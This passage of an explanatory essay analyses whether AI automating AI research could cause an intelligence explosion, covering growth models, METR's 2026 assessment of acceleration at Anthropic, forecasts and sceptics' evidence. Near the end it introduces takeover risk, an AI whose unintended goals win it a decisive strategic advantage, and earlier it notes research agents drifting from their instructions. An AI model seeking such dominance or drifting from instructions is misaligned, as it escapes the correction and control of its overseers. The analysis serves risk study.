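The equation assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied partial automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the paper that began the economic literature on this question. They found conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. They also warned that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however good machines become at everything else.

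If a research project has 100 equally long tasks, all of them necessary, and AI does 90 of them instantly, people can put all their time into the other ten and the project goes ten times as fast. It can't go any faster until AI takes over some of those ten, so running more copies of the same AI doesn't help. If AI then takes over half of the remaining tasks each year, the speed of research doubles each year.

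*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines improvements in efficiency and capability in one model. When AI technology improves by 1%, each unit of computing power provides η% more AI research labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. In the model, doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing too little of another.

In the extreme case, where machine labour cannot make up for missing human labour at all, η stops mattering as soon as machine labour is plentiful. The pace of research then depends on how thinly people are spread over the tasks left to them, and the condition for acceleration becomes λ × μ > β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of the technology would have to remove about 44% of the remaining human tasks. Because the condition depends on how quickly the human share keeps falling, no single level of partial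 automation starts an explosion.

Models that measure only efficiency have the opposite weakness. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that they describe a "labour explosion", with ever more copies of an AI that gets no cleverer. They may underestimate what would happen, because AIs doing research could also work on making their successors cleverer, and nobody has yet modelled that part well.

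### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

AI research also needs computing power, because researchers test a new training method by training models with it. A thousand times as many researchers would not have a thousand times as many chips. If research labor and computing power are substitutes, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better, but if the two are complements, the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

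Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The table shows how much effective research a company gets as its labour grows while its computing power stays the same, if both inputs have equal weight.

| Research labour | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Borderline (σ = 1) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

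When σ is below 1, no amount of labour can raise effective research above a fixed limit, which here is twice the starting level. An explosion driven by software alone then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as technology advances. This condition is much harder to meet than λ exceeding β, which is no longer enough. If β were negative, human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, but no such explosion has happened.

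Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. As wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace employees with computing power will buy much more computing power per employee.

They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so labour and computing power were strong substitutes. When they counted experiments nearly as large as the company's largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

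The difference comes from how the price of computing is measured. Suppose wages double, the price of a unit of computing falls tenfold, and the largest models come to need a hundred times as much computing. Relative to wages, a unit of computing has become twenty times cheaper, but a full-size experiment has become five times more expensive. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the price is measured per unit, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as one does when it can substitute for labor. If it is measured per experiment, they were paying more for something they could not do without.

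So the dispute is largely about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better algorithms wouldn't remove the shortage, because they improve small experiments and full-size models equally. Predicting the results of large experiments from small ones more accurately would help. An AI that could learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size could run ten times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their model, but as a fixed number.

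They could not tell from their data which of the two versions is right. They had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They assumed that a company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would not matter, but if the ratio changed over time, their estimates could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues report a later and very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

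An experiment inside a company would provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour would cost less, and the cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams could work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

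Computing power for training may also be a limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many improvements in algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training computing power. If a company has 10 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, leaves capability at 100 until the company buys more chips.

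They add a reason why this may not last. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept buying more chips, which made such algorithms the most valuable to look for. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of them. So although past progress depended on growing computing power, the record doesn't show that this was necessary.

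### Feedback through chips and money

Software is only one part of the loop. AI might also help to design better chips, and an economy with better AI could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors whose discoveries make research in the others more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these links, together with the effect of higher output on research spending, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

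Such links can make two weak loops into a strong one. Suppose that doubling the level of software technology multiplies yearly progress in software by 1.62, and that doubling the level of hardware technology multiplies it by 1.32. Neither is enough to raise the percentage growth rate of software, because progress has to more than double when the technology doubles. But if both technologies double together, progress in software becomes 1.62 × 1.32, or about 2.14, times as fast. If hardware responds in the same way, the percentage growth rates of both rise.

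In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI automates tasks fast enough.

The simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, which nobody has achieved, so it can't be used to predict when or whether that will happen. It does weaken the common objection that software research on its own would run out of ideas or chips, because a small amount of automation in other sectors could keep it going. But the links between sectors work at different speeds, since a new algorithm can be in use within days while a better chip needs a factory. Six years is about long enough to plan, build and start up one or two generations of chip plants, so the result is sensitive to any delay that the equations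 leave out.

The loop through money can also operate inside one company. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data to train the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening already. The loop can speed up progress at a company even if the wider economy hardly changes, and it eases the shortage of chips that would hold back a loop that improved only software. But for now, AI companies pay for much of their research with investors' money, so their spending depends partly on what investors expect from AI and could fall even as the models improve.

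### Testing the condition on present systems

The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated applies to AI as it is now, with people still doing part of the research. To derive it, they multiplied three numbers, whose product has to exceed 1:

1. *The return to research.* Efficiency has tripled each year while research effort, counting both staff and computing power, has also roughly tripled. The return is therefore 1.
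2. *The effect of efficiency on capability.* Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to their index, so a tripling adds about seven.
3. *The effect of capability on research.* This is how much each extra point on the index raises research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence for it.

With a return of 1, efficiency can triple again the following year only if research effort triples too. Without more people or chips, AI has to supply the whole increase. The seven points gained from one year's progress must therefore triple research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

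They estimated the actual figure from the 16-point rise in score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave little or no help at the start, and used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than ten times as productive.

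Even if the survey answers aren't exaggerated, the 9% is probably too high, because staff labour is only one input to research. If programmers work four times as fast but have the same chips for experiments, research speeds up by less than four times. On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and the last few points may have helped much more than the first few.

The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one of the estimates they list suggests, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that means research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, the same rate of progress implies a lower return and a higher threshold, about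 32% if effort grows tenfold a year.

So the calculation does not show that the loop is too weak today. It is still the best attempt so far to work out what would have to be true for the loop to be strong enough. A company could check the calculation's most uncertain number by measuring how much research its staff get done with an older model and with a newer one.

There is some direct evidence that adding more AI labour currently has limits. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human work continued to bring gains at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. A more capable AI could find improvements that these agents missed, so the test is weak evidence of how the next generation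 will do.

These results are consistent with the six-year simulation. Davidson and colleagues describe what could happen after software research is fully automated, while the 9% estimate comes from a period when AI was mostly an assistant. An economy could stay well below the threshold until AI can do nearly all of the work, then cross it quickly when AI takes over the last human tasks.

### Why the length of each round matters

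All these models treat improvement as continuous, but real feedback loops run in rounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, an Oxford University researcher, worked out how much this changes the mathematics.

He gave each round its own generation time and proved that the loop reaches a finite-time singularity only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
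2. Capability must grow past every finite level as the rounds continue.

Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if their lengths add up to a finite total, which can fail to happen even when the lengths approach zero. If the generations take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, and only about 12,000 fit into the first ten years.

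The second condition is easy to meet because the gains can shrink from round to round, as long as their total has no ceiling. But even huge gains can't make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. Suppose each round adds the square of the existing capability. In a continuous model, this produces a singularity. With rounds of fixed length, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, over 3 million. It never becomes infinite, but if each round takes six months, it reaches that level in two and a half years.

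A singularity can also be undramatic, as Moravec had found with exponents just above 1. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time shrinks only slightly faster than in the series 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each generation adds less than the last. If the first generation takes a year, the singularity arrives after about a century.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. AI can rewrite a model's surrounding software in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains soon run out if the model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months. Replacing the most advanced machines for making chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson had considered AI that would shorten generations by speeding up the training of its successors, but they did not suggest that this could go on forever.

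If there is a minimum generation time, he expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, the growth rate rises, making progress super-exponential. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Progress then levels off as the technology approaches some limit.

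Suppose that each round of improvement makes AI 50% more capable, that the first round takes 12 months, and that each later one takes a quarter less time than the last. If rounds can be arbitrarily short, the equation gives infinite capability after 48 months. If no round can take less than a month, AI is only about 130 times as capable after 48 months as it was at the start. It then keeps improving by 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year, until it reaches a limit. The one-month minimum therefore gives governments hardly any more time.

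The limit could be far below the highest possible intelligence. Ord suggests growth could stop at the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do, or earlier, because of missing data or a weakness in the AI that began the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Writers who assume the result would be a perfectly rational or nearly all-knowing machine are assuming that none of these limits applies.

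This also makes it harder to recognise an explosion from early measurements. If an AI measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the simple power-law equation would imply a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach infinity. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

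AI that does AI research could be dangerous even if progress didn't keep accelerating. If AI made progress ten times as fast as people alone could, and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of change.

### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average number of tasks a system completes before it makes a mistake. A system that is right 99% of the time makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time about once in 1,000. If a system is right every time, the average is infinite. A graph of this measure would then show a singularity, even though the percentage of correct answers had only risen to 100%.

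Ord compares this to a problem in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates and not from the black hole itself.

The choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale matters less here than it did in the argument about chess ratings. It can change whether growth counts as super-exponential, but if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. A bigger problem is that a measure may cover only some of the abilities people care about, or have a natural maximum that isn't obvious. For example, algorithmic efficiency could rise sharply while AI remained poor at work where answers are hard to check, because current training methods rely heavily on checking answers.

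METR's widely used "time horizon" has a similar weakness. It measures how long a task can be, based on the time a skilled person would need, before an AI system is likely to fail. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in the test at any length. It might still learn new jobs more slowly than a person, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power.

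## 2025 and 2026: how much AI is speeding up AI research

In early 2025 METR ran a trial to measure how much AI tools help programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

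In February 2026 METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

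The first trial is now a poor guide to how useful AI is, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

### Surveys and lines of code

The survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain has this problem. Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026 about Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The company thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on such estimates. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic could do equally well without AI if its technical staff somehow fitted four hours of work into every hour, meetings included. The author thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing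 and coarse questions.

Anthropic also measures how much of its code Claude writes. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share doesn't show how fast the research went. Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of the week writing code, and AI takes over 80% of that work. This frees a fifth of the week, so the researcher gets 1.25 times as much done, or no more than before if checking the AI's code takes up the time saved.

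The eightfold rise in code per engineer shows how much faster engineers produce code, not how much faster research advances. AI can write longer programs than a person would for the same job, and it makes low-priority work quick enough to be worth doing. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes didn't speed up the next model by four years. More code also needs more checking, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

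Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argued that eight times the code implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Under a standard economic formula, if coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. With a weight of one-half, output rises 2.8-fold. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions, and the one about code quality is doubtful. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

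### Faster progress on public tests

A better approach is to ask whether AI systems themselves have started to improve faster. METR's time horizon grew at an increasing rate. The first three rows below use doubling times from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), and the last uses an estimate from *METR Time Horizons* made after METR revised its test in early 2026.

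| Period | Time horizon doubles every | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of early 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The acceleration on the test is real, but AI doing AI research may not be the cause. Starting in 2024, companies put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which works especially well when a computer can check the answers. A company that starts by spending 1% of its training budget on this method can increase that share tenfold, and then nearly tenfold again, but after that it can't grow any more. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

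Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no comparable change on a fourth measure, in which models have no outside tools, although there was little earlier data to compare with.

The growth of a total can also speed up when the growth of its parts doesn't. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth sped up.

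Mythos Preview followed in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines why it scored so far above the earlier trend. One possible reason is that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. If so, progress might later slow towards its old pace. Outsiders could not test this explanation, because Anthropic does not publish how much computing power it uses and had stronger unreleased models.

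### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence so far, because it draws on data from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

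METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported more broadly that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR considered the link between performance on well-specified tasks and real-world ability uncertain.

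The public part of the evidence is the AECI, which combines many tests into one score. It is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The index is roughly logarithmic, so "twice as fast" means more than double the yearly growth in effective compute. If the AECI has a similar scale to the index that Cunningham and colleagues used, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute, and a rise of 30 points a year to a hundredfold increase.

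According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the estimate's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the comparison period, because if Anthropic made unusually slow progress before late 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

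With models from all developers included, the ratio drops to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. In any case, a ratio of 1.9 at one company does not mean that the whole industry is moving 1.9 times as fast.

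Adding the scores of unreleased models made the result considerably stronger and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. The newer unreleased models, however, continued along the steeper line. A jump may still explain part of the change, since a forum user who redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted quite well.

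METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

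Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore examine the case that progress sped up, but has to trust METR's judgement that AI was the main reason.

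There are fairly good reasons to trust METR. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It was also willing to contradict Anthropic. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a ratio of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed one of its early warning thresholds.

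### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress depends on more than researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

| What speeds up | By how much | Main assumption |
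|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | about 2 times | METR's central estimate is right and AI is the cause |
| Improvement of software | 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 | Training compute grows no faster than before |
| Researchers' work, at the start of the acceleration | 4 to 9 times | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally |
| Researchers' work, today | about 10 times | Faster progress has used up the easier ideas |

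The first step divides the growth in effective compute between hardware and software. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while hardware still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software normally contributed two-thirds of the growth, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widened the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

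In the second step, Cotra assumes that labour and experiments contribute equally and can partly replace each other, which is the borderline case (σ = 1) in the economists' models. The pace of software research then rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. The result is sensitive to the weights. A pace 2.5 times as fast requires about 4 times the labour if labour has a weight of two-thirds, and about 16 times if it has a weight of one-third. If the two inputs are strong complements, even unlimited labour may not be enough.

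The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and new chips used to offset this at the old pace, but faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra estimated today's speed-up at perhaps ten times, but said it could be substantially more or less.

That uncertainty is large. Suppose software used to triple in efficiency each year, with research effort also tripling, and then began to improve 2.5 times as fast. On Cotra's other assumptions, researchers would need to work about 6 times as fast at first, 14 times as fast after three months and 32 times as fast after six months to sustain that pace. Her estimate of ten therefore holds only if the acceleration due to AI is recent or returns to research are better than assumed here.

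Cotra noted that ten is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR considered this very loose evidence. The agreement between these two uncertain figures adds some support, but the programmers in METR's first trial also agreed that AI had sped them up when it had not.

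A tenfold speed-up would also be more valuable than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra's figure describes researchers who do everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking, so they avoid the losses that come from crowding more people onto the same work. She doubted that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### Forecasts move closer

If the speed-up compounds, Cotra wrote, the "naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The speed-up will keep compounding only if AI gets better at the parts of research that people still do and experiments do not become the bottleneck.

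The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years, reached similar dates. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This put the real world about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

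They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
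|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

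The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them rely on the same few sources: METR's assessment, Anthropic's internal data and its staff's estimates of their own speed. Only the last method models how automation would feed back into progress. It gives a later date if its runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. The model had given the November figure a very low probability, which is a good reason to doubt its next prediction. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

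Forecasters had revised their dates earlier in the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. Cotra predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

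A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that these forecasters had underestimated progress, but do not show that their new dates are right.

### The sceptics' evidence

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam made the opposite case in September, shortly before METR published its assessment. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But Naam saw no sign of a runaway acceleration, and he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing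 down.

Naam's claim is about self-sustaining acceleration, so fast progress does not refute it. He said he might be wrong, as forecasters of AI progress have often been, and called for better data. He estimates a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues do.

Other evidence suggests that AI is much weaker at some parts of research than at others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors clearly rejected the results. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, failed to respond creatively to flaws in the research design and were poor at backing out of dead ends. They also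 managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge other people's attempts at their research question harshly. But the result fits METR's other findings. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

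Anthropic's experiments show the same contrast, though the company is more optimistic. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

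Anthropic also tested research judgement by finding 129 moments in real projects where a researcher had gone off course and asking models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how each project turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's decision 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

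*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, argues that better agents are not by themselves evidence of a better process for making agents. This is close to Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong RSI.

If AI has greatly sped up research, discoveries in other fields might be arriving faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in trend in public records, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* reports that the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply by August, and mathematical results somewhat. Optimisations, such as more efficient algorithms, showed no dramatic change, though they are the closest of the three to the work that makes AI cheaper to train. But AI companies have good reason to keep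 such discoveries secret, so public records could miss most of them.

### What the November data settle

At least for well-specified tasks at one company, METR's assessment counters Naam's point that there was no sign of acceleration. It also weakens the argument that computing power is a bottleneck on AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that labour has accelerated while computing power has kept growing at its earlier rate. If research depended strictly on the scarcer of the two, extra labour would have made little difference. A doubled pace therefore rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, provided METR is right that AI was the main cause.

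It does not rule out that a bottleneck will appear later, or that progress depends on ever larger training runs. Tom Davidson considered a later bottleneck the most plausible version all along. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

The sceptics' evidence about open-ended research also still holds. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". This is consistent with a doubled pace, because people can choose the experiments while AI codes and runs them much faster. The pace could then keep rising only until choosing experiments, or waiting for their results, took up nearly all the time.

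Cotra's estimate allows a rough check of whether the acceleration can sustain itself. On the trend line in METR's graph, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. If AI made researchers ten times as fast over that year, and labour counts for half of research effort, total effort rose a little over threefold, or about 4% per point. If research depended only on labour, the figure would be about 8%. Both are below the 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, assuming the two indexes have similar scales. This check has the same uncertainties as their calculation, so it does not rule out a self-sustaining loop, but there is still no evidence of one.

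Davidson came to a similar view. He took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. He thought the second point "still could go either way". Even without continued acceleration, he expected full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he did not think the world could handle.

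Anthropic's progress is not a discontinuity by the standard AI Impacts used for earlier technologies, which was a jump of at least ten years ahead of the trend. Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year, which puts it slightly less than a year ahead. The jump at Mythos Preview, over eight months of progress in two months, was about half a year ahead of the trend.

The data support an acceleration, and AI is probably its main cause. They cannot yet show whether the pace is still rising, because with one year of new data, a single lasting increase in speed can look almost the same on a graph as the first year of a continuing acceleration. If the index rises even faster in 2027 without faster growth in chips or staff, that would be much stronger evidence for a self-reinforcing loop.

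## Which catastrophic risks the argument helps to analyse

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the speed of takeoff mainly to ask who would end up in control. A project that gained a decisive strategic advantage from a fast takeoff could dominate the world. If the project's AI had goals that its makers did not intend, the AI itself could end up with that advantage.

Bostrom's fast takeoff would be over within days, whereas the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic has happened over months. Even so, the speed of the loop affects how long people have to correct errors, whether flaws pass from one AI system to the next, how far a leader can pull ahead, and how easily a few people could seize power. These dangers can arise without a finite-time singularity, or even without progress that keeps accelerating.

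### Time to notice and correct errors

Suppose a company takes three months to review the safety of a new model while its researchers continue developing the next one. At the old pace, the research advances by three months during the review. If progress is twice as fast, it advances by the equivalent of six months, and if progress is ten times as fast, by two and a half years. At ten times the speed, the reviewers would have to finish in nine days to keep the gap at three months of old-pace progress.

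The company could stop development until the review was over. But at ten times the speed, a three-month pause means giving up as much progress as the company used to make in two and a half years. The company therefore gives up more by being cautious as the loop speeds up, especially if rivals don't pause.

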